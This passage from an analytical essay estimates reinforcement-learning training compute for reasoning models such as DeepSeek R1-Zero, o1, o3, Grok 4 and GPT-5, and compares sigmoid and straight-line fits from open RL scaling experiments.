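Erdil probably overestimated the number of rollouts because he took "batch size" to mean the number of questions, while DeepSeek used it to mean the total number of answers. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek multiplies 32 questions by 16 answers and calls the result, 512, the training batch size. If the 1,024 in its earlier work was a batch size in the same sense, it already included the 64 answers to each question, and Erdil multiplied by 64 a second time. With 1,024 answers per step, he would have estimated 8.2 million rollouts, only about 1.5 times the actual number.

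Each training step used 512 answers, though DeepSeek's disclosure could be misread as meaning 8,192. DeepSeek generated answers in blocks of 8,192, split each block into 16 smaller batches, and defined a step as a single update of the model, which used one batch. The timing supports this reading. Steps averaged 69 seconds, and at 50 tokens per second a model can write only about 3,400 tokens in that time. That is too short for a typical late-training answer, so the model could not have written a new set of answers before every update.

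### Why the chips did so little arithmetic

Correcting the number of rollouts alone would have made Erdil's cost estimate worse. His formula gives 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP for 10,400 steps, with 512 answers per step and 4,000 tokens per answer. At 23% utilisation, this would take about 5,000 GPU-hours and cost $10,000, but DeepSeek used 20 times as many hours.

Erdil considered whether utilisation might be much lower in RL. Using his token count, he calculated that it would have to fall to around 5% for RL to cost as much as pretraining, and he thought such figures unrealistic. The disclosed numbers imply even lower utilisation, at most 2.3%. That estimate leaves out the computation DeepSeek uses to pass the answers through a reference copy of the model and to make a separate forward pass when it updates the weights. Including it would raise the top of the range to perhaps 3% or 4%.

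Waiting for long answers probably explains much of the lost time. The 198-hour run consisted of about 650 cycles, each a block of generation followed by 16 updates, so a cycle averaged 18 minutes. At 50 tokens per second, an answer that reaches the original limit of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes, and one that reaches the later limit of 65,536 takes 22 minutes. If at least one answer in every block ran to the limit, generation would take 143 of the 198 hours. For much of that time, most of the block's 8,192 answers would already be finished and many of the chips would be nearly idle.

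That calculation is rough, since DeepSeek may have generated text faster than 50 tokens per second, and some blocks may have had no answer that long. But the company's engineers evidently saw that long answers caused delays. They had the model draft several tokens ahead, and DeepSeek lists a shorter wait for the longest answers as one benefit. The chips also lost time between stages, when the system moved one set of models out of their memory to make room for the next.

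The same inefficiency appears in the cost per token. R1-Zero's $202,000 comes to between $4.70 and $9.50 per million tokens generated in training, while DeepSeek charged customers $1.10 per million for V3's output. Part of the difference is the cost of updating the model, which serving customers does not require. An outsider who had the right token count but used the sale price would have underestimated the cost of RL several times over.

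Erdil's check on time was surprisingly accurate. He expected the run to take seven to eight days, and it took a little over eight. His inputs were quite different from the real ones, however. He assumed 8,000 rounds of generation with typical answers of 4,000 tokens, while DeepSeek ran 650 rounds that had to wait for much longer answers. He also assumed DeepSeek used the same 2,048 chips as in pretraining, four times as many as it used for R1-Zero. This difference explains most of his fivefold error in GPU-hours.

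### Chip time and arithmetic

Erdil's compute estimate for R1-Zero is about 5 times too high in GPU-hours and about 50 to 100 times too high in FLOP. On a logarithmic compute axis, the FLOP error would span nearly half the width of OpenAI's o3 chart.

How large RL looks next to pretraining also depends on the unit. R1-Zero's RL took 3.8% as much chip time as V3's pretraining, on the same type of chip, but only 0.2% to 0.4% as much arithmetic. Both figures support Erdil's broader conclusion that RL had cost much less than pretraining. They are also a reason for caution about xAI's slide for Grok 4, which showed RL compute about equal to pretraining compute without naming a unit. If the bars measured chip time, and xAI's chips slowed down as much during RL as DeepSeek's did, the RL would have involved only a tenth to a twentieth as much arithmetic as the pretraining. The difference would be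 smaller if xAI had found a way to keep its chips busier.

R1's fine-tuning, in contrast, probably took little GPU time despite involving a substantial amount of arithmetic. After R1's first round of RL, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on about 805,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens. It went through them two or three times, which took roughly 2 to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. That could be from 15% to 46% of the arithmetic in R1-Zero's RL. But fine-tuning resembles pretraining and can use the chips much more efficiently than RL. At the pretraining speed, it would have needed only about 1,500 to 2,300 GPU-hours, around 2% of R1-Zero's total. Erdil had called the cost of this step negligible, which is correct if cost means money.

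### Peer review at Nature

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature on 17 September, gave the step and batch figures and put the training cost in a supplement. The first version of the paper, from January, had no cost or hardware figures. DeepSeek submitted these figures as part of the journal's peer review, according to the German technology site heise's *DeepSeek-R1*.

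DeepSeek may have disclosed the cost without a referee asking for it. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of Nature's news report, describes how DeepSeek responded to the referees by toning down language that made the model sound human and clarifying technical details, including the kinds of training data and the model's safety. The article does not list the cost among those changes.

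Peer review produced more detail than any product launch had. One referee, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, told Science News, in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand". Another, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, told Nature that without a norm of sharing much of this process publicly, it is very hard to judge whether such systems pose risks.

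Referees can check whether the published figures agree with one another, and most of them do. Multiplying 512 chips by 198 hours gives 101,376 GPU-hours, and the dollar amounts follow from the assumed price. But referees would need DeepSeek's records to confirm that a run lasted 198 hours.

DeepSeek's figures for the size of R1-Zero's training set are harder to reconcile. The company reports that R1-Zero went through its training questions 1.6 times, which at 32 questions per step implies a set of about 208,000. But its description of the data includes only about 80,000 reasoning questions, or 88,000 with a group of bug-fixing problems. R1-Zero may have trained on a larger set than the one described. The discrepancy does not affect the number of rollouts, which depends only on the number of steps and the batch size.

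### What $294,000 leaves out

The headlines about a $300,000 model left out most of the cost of producing it. The text of Scientific American's article did explain that this was on top of the roughly $6 million DeepSeek spent on the base model. By DeepSeek's own figures, pretraining V3 cost $5.3 million, so pretraining and the R1 work together cost about $5.6 million in chip time.

The figure also excludes experiments. Before training R1-Zero, DeepSeek tested its approach on a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model using a different type of chip, but it did not report the hours or the cost. It also applied R1-Zero's recipe to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained six smaller models on R1's data. The cost table has no entry for any of this work, for the staff who designed the system, or for the people who checked and rewrote some of its training examples.

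The comparison with Erdil's estimate is fair despite these omissions, because he also excluded experiments, staff and overheads. Both figures cover only the chip time for the training itself. However, the omissions make $294,000 a poor guide to what another company would have to spend to develop such a model from scratch, since it would first need a base model as good as V3 and would probably have some failed runs.

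Epoch AI's article still carried the original estimate, with no correction, in November 2025, two months after DeepSeek published its figures. Anyone who uses R1 as a stand-in for o1 should first decide whether to estimate chip time or arithmetic operations, and then start from the disclosed GPU-hours rather than Epoch's estimate.

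## How much compute went into training o1, o3, Grok 4 and their successors?

OpenAI and xAI have not published a FLOP figure for any of the models in their best-known charts. Outside estimates come mostly from Epoch AI, and each depends on several assumptions about chips, prices or similar models.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | What it covers | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 10²³ to 1.5 × 10²⁴, perhaps less | RL only | Assumed share of GPT-4o's compute |
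| o3 | 10²⁴ to 1.5 × 10²⁵, perhaps less | RL only | The same share, and the tenfold step from o1 |
| Grok 4 | About 5 × 10²⁶ | All training | xAI's statements about its chips |
| GPT-5 | About 5 × 10²⁵ | All training | Price and speed of its answers |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Under 10²⁶ | All training | A statement by Anthropic |

The ranges for o1 and o3 are calculations from Epoch's assumptions, and Epoch itself gives no figure for either model.

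### o1 and o3

For many closed models, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. It uses models whose compute is known to fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark, then reads off the compute that would produce the closed model's score. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch does not use the method on reasoning models, because longer thinking raises their scores without extra training.

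In May 2025, Epoch AI looked for comparable models instead. Besides DeepSeek-R1, it found two reasoning models with enough published detail. Nvidia reported that the RL for its Llama-Nemotron Ultra took 140,000 hours on H100 chips. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and Epoch assumed that the chips ran at 30% of that:

140,000 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 ≈ 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP

That is about 0.4% of the compute that Meta had used to pretrain the original base model, Llama 3.1 405B.

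Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, a model with 14 billion parameters, used far less compute. Its RL ran for 90 steps, each with 64 problems and 8 answers per problem. Epoch estimated from a chart that the answers averaged about 10,000 tokens, for a total of about 460 million tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the RL used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Including the compute used to generate the answers would raise this to about 5 × 10¹⁹.

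Both models did well on benchmarks, yet one used nearly 4,000 times as much RL compute as the other. We can infer little about o1 from them, mainly because both were trained on the output of other reasoning models before their RL began. Nvidia fine-tuned its model on reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft used reasoning generated by OpenAI's o3-mini. The two models' totals leave out the RL compute used to train DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. When OpenAI trained o1, there was no earlier reasoning model on the market whose output it could use.

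R1 is a better comparison, because R1-Zero had no such fine-tuning before its RL and the finished R1 scored about as well as o1. Epoch estimated 6 × 10²³ FLOP for R1, but DeepSeek's later disclosure showed that this was 50 to 100 times too high. The correction weakens Epoch's conclusion that o1 and o3 were probably not many orders of magnitude behind the largest training runs, which it based on two models having already used more than 10²³ FLOP for RL. R1 did not use that much, and Llama-Nemotron Ultra may not have either. If Nvidia's chips did as little arithmetic per hour in RL as DeepSeek's did, the model's 140,000 hours come to only 1 or 2 × 10²² FLOP.

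Epoch's other clue came from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in January 2025 that every company was still spending little on RL, and that "Spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains." At $2 per GPU-hour, $0.1M buys 50,000 hours and $1M buys 500,000, a range that includes R1-Zero's 101,000. Epoch was unsure whether Amodei had a particular model in mind. He presumably knew Anthropic's costs but was guessing at OpenAI's.

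In a later analysis of OpenAI's 2024 spending, Epoch AI assumed that training a model in the o1 family took between 1% and 30% as much compute as training its base model. It presumed that the full-sized models were built on GPT-4o, with training compute of 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Multiplying the low ends together and the high ends together gives 10²³ to 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for RL.

OpenAI's tenfold ratio narrows Epoch's range. If o3 used ten times as much RL compute as o1 and both models fall within the range, o1 used at most 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and o3 at least 10²⁴. This calculation doesn't account for the difference between the o3 that OpenAI previewed in December 2024, which Epoch's range covers, and the one it released in April 2025.

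The 1% floor is probably the weakest part of the estimate. R1-Zero is about as good as o1, but its RL took only 0.2% to 0.4% as many FLOP as its pretraining. OpenAI may have needed more, because o1's higher price suggests a larger model. It may also have needed less, because it had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023. If o1's RL took 0.2% of the low figure for GPT-4o, it would have used about 2 × 10²² FLOP.

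### Grok 4

xAI said more about its hardware than OpenAI did, so Epoch could start from chips. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, the equivalent of running all 200,000 chips in xAI's cluster for 51 days. It got there from what was known about Grok 3's training and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled it up. Epoch describes xAI's public statements as often vague and its own estimate as quite uncertain.

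It then priced the run in two ways. Renting the chips at about $2 an hour would have cost $490 million. Buying them, counting only the share of their useful life spent on Grok 4, and adding electricity also came to $490 million. The match supports the price per chip-hour, but both calculations assume the same number of chip-hours. If the run actually took 120 million, both methods would give about half the cost.

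Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the most of any known training run. This is hard to reconcile with the chip-hours. Dividing the FLOP by the chip-hours gives 565 trillion FLOP per second per chip, or 57% of an H100's peak in 16-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek achieved 385 trillion in pretraining on chips with the same peak, and far less in RL. xAI could have reached 565 trillion by using 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the peak. Otherwise, either the chip-hour figure is too low or the FLOP figure is too high.

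The launch slide shows equal bars for RL and pretraining. If the bars measure chip time, as some online commenters thought, RL may have involved several times less arithmetic than pretraining.

This is because generating text uses a chip inefficiently. A model generates one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. In pretraining the text already exists, so the chip can fetch the parameters once and apply them to thousands of tokens together.

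xAI's prices give a rough idea of the difference. It charged $3 per million tokens for text that Grok 4 reads and $15 per million for text that it writes. Reading a prompt is a similar job to pretraining, and writing takes up much of the chip time in RL. If the prices follow chip time, a chip does about a fifth as much arithmetic per hour when it is writing. They may not follow it closely, of course, since a company can charge whatever customers will pay.

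Epoch also assumes lower utilisation in RL than in pretraining, but its figures leave the size of the gap uncertain. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts utilisation at 15% to 35% in pretraining. For RL, its main text gives 5% to 20%, while its appendix gives 1% to 10%. If we compare the midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale, utilisation is about twice as high in pretraining as in RL using the main text's range, and about seven times as high using the appendix's.

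Suppose that xAI used half of the 246 million hours, or 123 million, for pretraining, and that its chips ran at 40% of their 16-bit peak during that stage. Pretraining would then have taken 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Arithmetic per hour in RL, relative to pretraining | RL (FLOP) | Whole run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |
| One half | 0.9 × 10²⁶ | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |
| One fifth | 0.35 × 10²⁶ | 2.1 × 10²⁶ |
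| One tenth, the milder end of R1-Zero's slowdown | 0.18 × 10²⁶ | 1.9 × 10²⁶ |

The highest estimate of Grok 4's RL compute is ten times the lowest, but the corresponding totals differ by less than a factor of two. The dispute therefore has little effect on estimates of the run's overall size, but it greatly affects where Grok 4 belongs on a curve of performance against RL compute.

None of the totals reaches Epoch's estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4. In 2025, Epoch estimated that Grok 3 took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If Grok 4's pretraining used the same amount, as the slide indicated, only about 0.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP remains for RL, which is less than a tenth of pretraining. That is close to the "one tenth" row, but it is unreliable because it is a small difference between two uncertain estimates.

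### GPT-5

OpenAI seems to have trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI concentrated on RL and other post-training, which it applied to a smaller base model. According to Epoch, most earlier language models used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training, but with the new methods a developer could cut pretraining roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch's example, a developer who once spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now match that model by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training.

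Epoch also thought that tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. On Ord's exchange rates, tripling RL compute is only as useful as increasing pretraining compute about 1.4-fold. These accounts conflict even though Epoch was describing a time when post-training was a tiny part of the budget, because Ord's rates are supposed to apply to that period too.

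A shortage of chips probably didn't force OpenAI to keep GPT-5 small. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate by Epoch's Josh You that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. If they were all as fast as H100s and ran at 40% of peak, they could do 10²⁶ FLOP in six days. But OpenAI needed most of them for customers and experiments, and Epoch thinks OpenAI was short of time, training data and compute for experiments on larger models. OpenAI was also under pressure from rivals to release something.

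Estimating GPT-5's compute directly starts with its size, which Epoch inferred from the price and speed of its answers. The logic for price is simple enough. A model uses 2 FLOP per active parameter to read a token, so the price of a token limits how many parameters the company can afford to use on it:

active parameters ≤ price per token × FLOP per dollar ÷ 2

OpenAI's public, discounted price for GPT-5 was about $0.62 per million input tokens. The other figures in this calculation are guesses. If a newer Nvidia chip costs $3.20 an hour to run and does 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic 60% of the time, one dollar buys 3.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the model could have about a trillion active parameters before OpenAI lost money on processing input. If OpenAI instead charges five times its costs and its chips are busy half as much of the time, the estimate drops to about 100 billion.

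Speed is a second clue to a model's size. A chip has to fetch every active parameter to generate a token, so a model that generates text quickly is probably not enormous. But providers can make a large model faster by spreading it over more chips, so estimates based on speed can also be wrong.

Epoch estimated pretraining compute from the model's size, using the 6-FLOP rule and a guess at the number of training tokens. It then assumed that RL had added between 10% and 200% of the pretraining compute. Its median estimate for the whole run was about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

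The RL assumption alone accounts for a lot of the uncertainty. The logarithmic midpoint of 10% and 200% is about 45%, and a total of 5 × 10²⁵ at that share implies about 3.45 × 10²⁵ for pretraining. Holding pretraining there gives:

| RL as a share of pretraining | RL (FLOP) | Whole run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 45% | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 5.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 100% | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 6.9 × 10²⁵ |
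| 200% | 6.9 × 10²⁵ | 10.4 × 10²⁵ |

The estimate of GPT-5's total training compute varies by a factor of 2.7, and the estimate of its RL compute by a factor of 20. This is enough to tell roughly how large GPT-5's training was, but not to place GPT-5 on a chart like the one for o3, because a factor of 20 spans more than a tenfold step on the axis.

Whether GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 depends on the estimate for GPT-4.5. Epoch had estimated from benchmark scores that GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-5 would have used more than that if its RL share was above about 85%, which is well within Epoch's range. For its breakdown of OpenAI's spending, however, Epoch assumed that GPT-4.5 used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation, that comes to between 1.2 and 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and even the low end is above the highest total in the table. The evidence about chips is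 more direct than the evidence from scores, so Epoch is probably right that GPT-5 used less. But its two estimates for GPT-4.5 differ by a factor of about two to nine.

### Experiments and unreleased models

All these estimates cover only the final training run, which is a small part of what a company spends on research compute. Epoch estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that about a tenth of it went to the final runs of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

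Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed similar figures when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared the companies' reported spending with the estimated cost of training their released models. Final runs took 22.6% of the research compute budget at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, against 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's share is uncertain because much of it comes from a video model that may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the company's video models, the share drops to about 12%.

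These are shares of spending. The final run's share of the computation performed is probably larger, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, as jobs fail and engineers stop to debug them.

This overhead could be especially important for RL. A developer has to find out which problems, scoring rules and settings work, and every failed attempt uses compute that never appears on a scaling plot. A tenfold increase between two points on OpenAI's chart describes only the final RL run, and the compute used to work out how to run it may have grown faster or slower. A company that copies a leader's methods, or trains on answers from the leader's models, can skip part of this search. Denain and Wu thought this might explain MiniMax's higher share, but Z.ai doesn't fit that explanation, and three companies are too few to establish a pattern.

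### Anthropic's disclosure and the models of 2026

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that people tend to overestimate how much compute the company uses. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and some took much less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) also attributes the statement to McCandlish, but Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes it to his colleague Jared Kaplan. Both men worked on the 2020 scaling-law paper that reported its compute in petaflop/s-days.

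The limit covers RL as well as pretraining, according to a follow-up by McCandlish cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. That makes it more useful than a pretraining figure, but Anthropic didn't say how the compute was divided or which models were the exceptions.

The statement is surprising given Anthropic's earlier hints. According to a note posted by Willison (2025), Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and that future models would be much bigger. Epoch's speculative estimate for the next large model, Claude Opus 4, was 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Opus 4 came out in 2025, so the new limit doesn't apply to it. Still, either Epoch's estimate was too high or Anthropic trained most of its later models with less compute.

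Another forecaster revised his numbers the next day, and his revision shows how an estimate of this kind goes wrong. The LessWrong commenter Vladimir_Nesov had thought that the Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active parameters and saw 120 tokens per parameter. The 6-FLOP rule then gives

6 × 650 billion × (120 × 650 billion) ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

After Anthropic's statement, he lowered the parameters to about 450 billion and the tokens per parameter to 60, which gives 7 × 10²⁵. He had estimated the size partly from what Anthropic could profitably charge, so to fit the smaller model to the same prices, he had to assume that the chips serving customers were less busy. Each change was modest, but because the number of parameters enters the formula twice, cutting the model's size by less than a third alone halves the compute.

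His estimate of the hardware fell only by half, from 50,000 H100s to 25,000, because he had assumed 8-bit arithmetic and now assumes 16-bit, which runs at half the speed on those chips. Converting a FLOP figure into a number of chips can therefore be off by a factor of two if the precision isn't given.

Nesov thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, are probably among the exceptions. He guesses 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic for Fable 5, but Anthropic has published nothing that confirms it.

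Anthropic and OpenAI have also begun to publish pretraining loss, the measure that the early scaling papers used. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released a curve on 22 November that runs from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased model. Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Both charts plot loss against time, so neither has a compute axis.

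Loss also leaves out RL entirely, as Kaplan points out. In an example Radar Digital gives from his data, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had nearly the same pretraining loss, but their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. Something after pretraining must have produced most of that gain. The chart can't show how much of it came from RL, or how much compute the RL used.

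Less evidence is available for OpenAI's newest models. Epoch predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5, and OpenAI has published no figure that would confirm or refute this.

### Epoch's forecast for RL compute

In May 2025 Epoch forecast that growth in RL compute would soon have to slow. OpenAI had increased its RL compute tenfold between o1 and o3, which it announced only a few months apart. Epoch calculated that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every three to five months, it would probably reach the level of the largest training runs by 2026. After that it could grow only as fast as those runs, about fourfold a year.

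The date when RL compute catches up with the largest training runs depends heavily on the starting point. Epoch assumed that leading RL runs were near its figure for R1, 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and that the largest training runs were above 10²⁶. If the largest runs start at exactly 10²⁶ and grow fourfold a year, RL catches up between January and August 2026. If RL instead starts from the roughly 10²² FLOP actually performed in training R1-Zero, it catches up between July 2026 and August 2027. If o3 was already at 4 × 10²⁴, near the middle of its range, RL catches up in another five to nine months, around the end of 2025.

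By one measure, Epoch's forecast came true within two months. In July 2025, xAI showed a slide with equal bars for Grok 4's RL and pretraining. Epoch ranks Grok 4 as the largest known training run. If the bars show chip time, xAI spent about as much on RL as on pretraining, though RL still used far fewer FLOP.

There is less evidence for other companies. Epoch's estimate of GPT-5's RL compute ranges from 10% to 200% of its pretraining compute, so it is unclear which used more. In September 2025, Epoch still expected the rapid growth in RL compute to end in little more than a year at most, which suggests it thought most labs had not yet reached the limit.

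Anthropic's statement counts against the forecast, at least in FLOP. If most Claude models of 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP in total, their RL also took less than that, which is under a fifth of Epoch's figure for Grok 4. RL may well make up half or more of each model's training compute, but it hasn't grown to the size of the largest runs, as it would have if it had increased tenfold every few months.

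The largest training runs don't seem to have grown as fast as Epoch expected. In September 2026, 14 months after Grok 4's launch, Epoch still listed it as the largest known run. Epoch gives the trend as fivefold growth per year, which would have brought the largest run to about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then. Somebody may have trained a model that large without saying so.

A lack of money doesn't explain why the runs stayed small. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning revenue at a rate of $105 billion a year in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. At the price of chip time that Epoch used for Grok 4, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs roughly $100 million to $140 million, or 1% to 1.5%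 of that quarter's spending. Anthropic could have afforded an all-RL run of that size even if RL used the chips ten times less efficiently.

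## Can open experiments replace the missing curves?

Open experiments can show the shape of an RL scaling curve with numbers on both axes, but only for the models and problems the researchers chose. The most extensive one covered here is an October 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues from Meta and several universities. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare RL methods, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter model, and combined the best methods into a recipe they call ScaleRL.

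They first fine-tuned the model on written-out reasoning and then trained it on about 53,000 maths problems. A standard training step used 48 problems with 16 answers to each. They kept 1,000 of the problems out of training and measured the model's average pass rate on them every 100 steps, with 16 attempts at each problem. Their main plots show this pass rate against GPU-hours.

### The sigmoid

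Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to the scores:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the score before RL and A is the ceiling, the score that the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. If f is the fraction of the gain made so far, the same formula can be written as

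f / (1 − f) = (C / C_mid)^B

Every tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the odds f / (1 − f) by 10^B.

The fit for the longest run used scores between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, excluding earlier ones because they often depart from the S-shape. It gave a ceiling of 64.5%, a B of 1.70 and a midpoint of about 10,900 GPU-hours. Scores from the rest of the run, up to 100,000 GPU-hours, followed the predicted curve closely.

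The forecast was good, but the test was not very hard. The fitted curve put the model at 93% of its possible gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000, so the curve could rise by at most three percentage points in the second half of the run, which was used to test the forecast. Three repeats of a smaller run suggested an error of about two points on any fitted ceiling. The researchers also trained a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, and predicted its scores up to 45,000 GPU-hours from the first 16,000. That test was somewhat harder because the fitted gain rose from 90% to 98% of the possible total over that range.

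The sigmoid got the flattening right. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law, the usual form for pretraining, to the same stretch of the 8-billion-parameter run, it predicted a ceiling of 100%. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours instead of 1,500 lowered the power law's ceiling to 74%, while the sigmoid's stayed at 64.5%.

### What moves the ceiling

Each ceiling in this study applies to one model, one set of problems and one training method. Changing any of these can change the ceiling, as the fitted values for four of the runs show.

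| Run | Ceiling A | Steepness B | Midpoint (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, standard settings | 61.0% | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| Longer answers, up to about 32,000 tokens | 64.5% | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| Larger batch, 2,048 instead of 768 | 64.5% | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 71.0% | 1.65 | 4,242 |

Longer answers and larger batches both slowed early progress but raised the ceiling by 3.5 points. A team that compared the settings after a few thousand GPU-hours would have picked the wrong ones. The larger model improved faster early on and had a higher ceiling, passing the smaller model's best score with a sixth of the RL compute.

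Numerical precision had a bigger effect than either. The chips that generate answers and the chips that update the model run different software, which gives slightly different probabilities for the same token. The RL algorithm uses the ratio of those probabilities, so small mismatches distort the updates. Computing the model's final layer in 32-bit arithmetic on both sets of chips raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. The choice of loss function, the formula that turns scores into updates, also changed the ceiling substantially.

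Other choices, including how the algorithm averages over tokens and normalises the scores, mostly changed the speed. One of the more useful was to keep the generating chips working continuously and have them switch to each new version of the model as soon as it is ready. This cuts the idle time that probably made DeepSeek's R1-Zero run so inefficient.

Whether a choice changes the ceiling or only the speed can depend on the rest of the recipe, however. Khatri and colleagues reversed one choice at a time in the finished recipe, using 16,000 GPU-hours for each run. Most of the ceilings stayed within the two-point margin of error, even without the precision fix or with the older loss function. The nine-point gain from better precision was therefore specific to a weaker recipe, which was more sensitive to the mismatch. The fix did help again on Llama 4 Scout.

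This makes a laboratory's chart harder to interpret, because two points may lie on curves with different ceilings if the laboratory changed its methods between them.

### Two ceilings for the same short curve

A short stretch of curve reveals little about its ceiling, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a model scores 10% before RL, then rises from 33% to 66% as RL compute grows a hundredfold. Ord read that rise off o1's training panel, but the 10% is an assumption because OpenAI did not publish o1's starting score.

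If the ceiling is 80%, the possible gain is 70 points. The model has gained 23 of those points at the first dot and 56 at the last. If f is the fraction of the possible gain achieved, the odds f / (1 − f) rise 8.2-fold, from 0.49 to 4. A 100-fold increase in compute multiplies the odds by 100^B, so B is about 0.46. If the ceiling is 100%, the possible gain is 90 points, the odds rise from 0.34 to 1.65, and B is about 0.34. Both curves pass exactly through both dots.

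| Compute, relative to the first dot | Ceiling 80% | Ceiling 100% | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 10 | 51% | 49% | 49.5% |
| 100 | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 80% | 82.5% |
| 10,000 | 78% | 90% | 99% |

The two sigmoids differ by about two points halfway between the dots. That is roughly the noise that remains after averaging 64 attempts at each problem on a test of one or two AIME papers, so the dots in the middle could not show which curve is right. Ord read the chart as a straight line, which runs between the two sigmoids.

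After another hundredfold increase in compute, the curves are 12 points apart. A developer on the lower curve would gain almost nothing from more RL without changing its method, while a developer on the upper curve would still be improving. The o1 panel is compatible with either curve and with many in between.

Both values of B in the example are far below those in the ScaleRL table. With a B of 1.70, a model goes from 10% to 90% of its possible gain while compute increases about 13-fold. OpenAI's o1 panel climbs steadily over a hundredfold increase in compute, and the o3 chart climbs over a ten-thousandfold increase. A single run on a fixed set of problems should have levelled off well before then if it behaves as ScaleRL does.

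One explanation is that OpenAI kept adding problems, improving its methods or lengthening the answers, so its line joins points from several S-curves, each with a higher ceiling than the last. AIME might also produce gentler curves than the ScaleRL validation problems, but the open AIME fits from 2026, with B values from 0.96 to 1.71, give little support for that.

### A straight line, a sigmoid or a power law?

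Those AIME fits come from *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, the October 2026 Berkeley study that found straight-line forecasts more accurate for mathematics than for coding and planning. The Berkeley team trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, in two runs. One used 48,000 maths problems, and the other added 5,000 coding problems. At each step, the model generated 16 answers to each of 512 problems. The team fitted a straight line and a sigmoid to the scores up to step 200, then continued both runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute.

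Up to step 200, the two laws were often nearly indistinguishable. After that, the maths run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off as the sigmoid predicted, on several benchmarks and on average. A fairly small change in the training problems changed which law forecast better.

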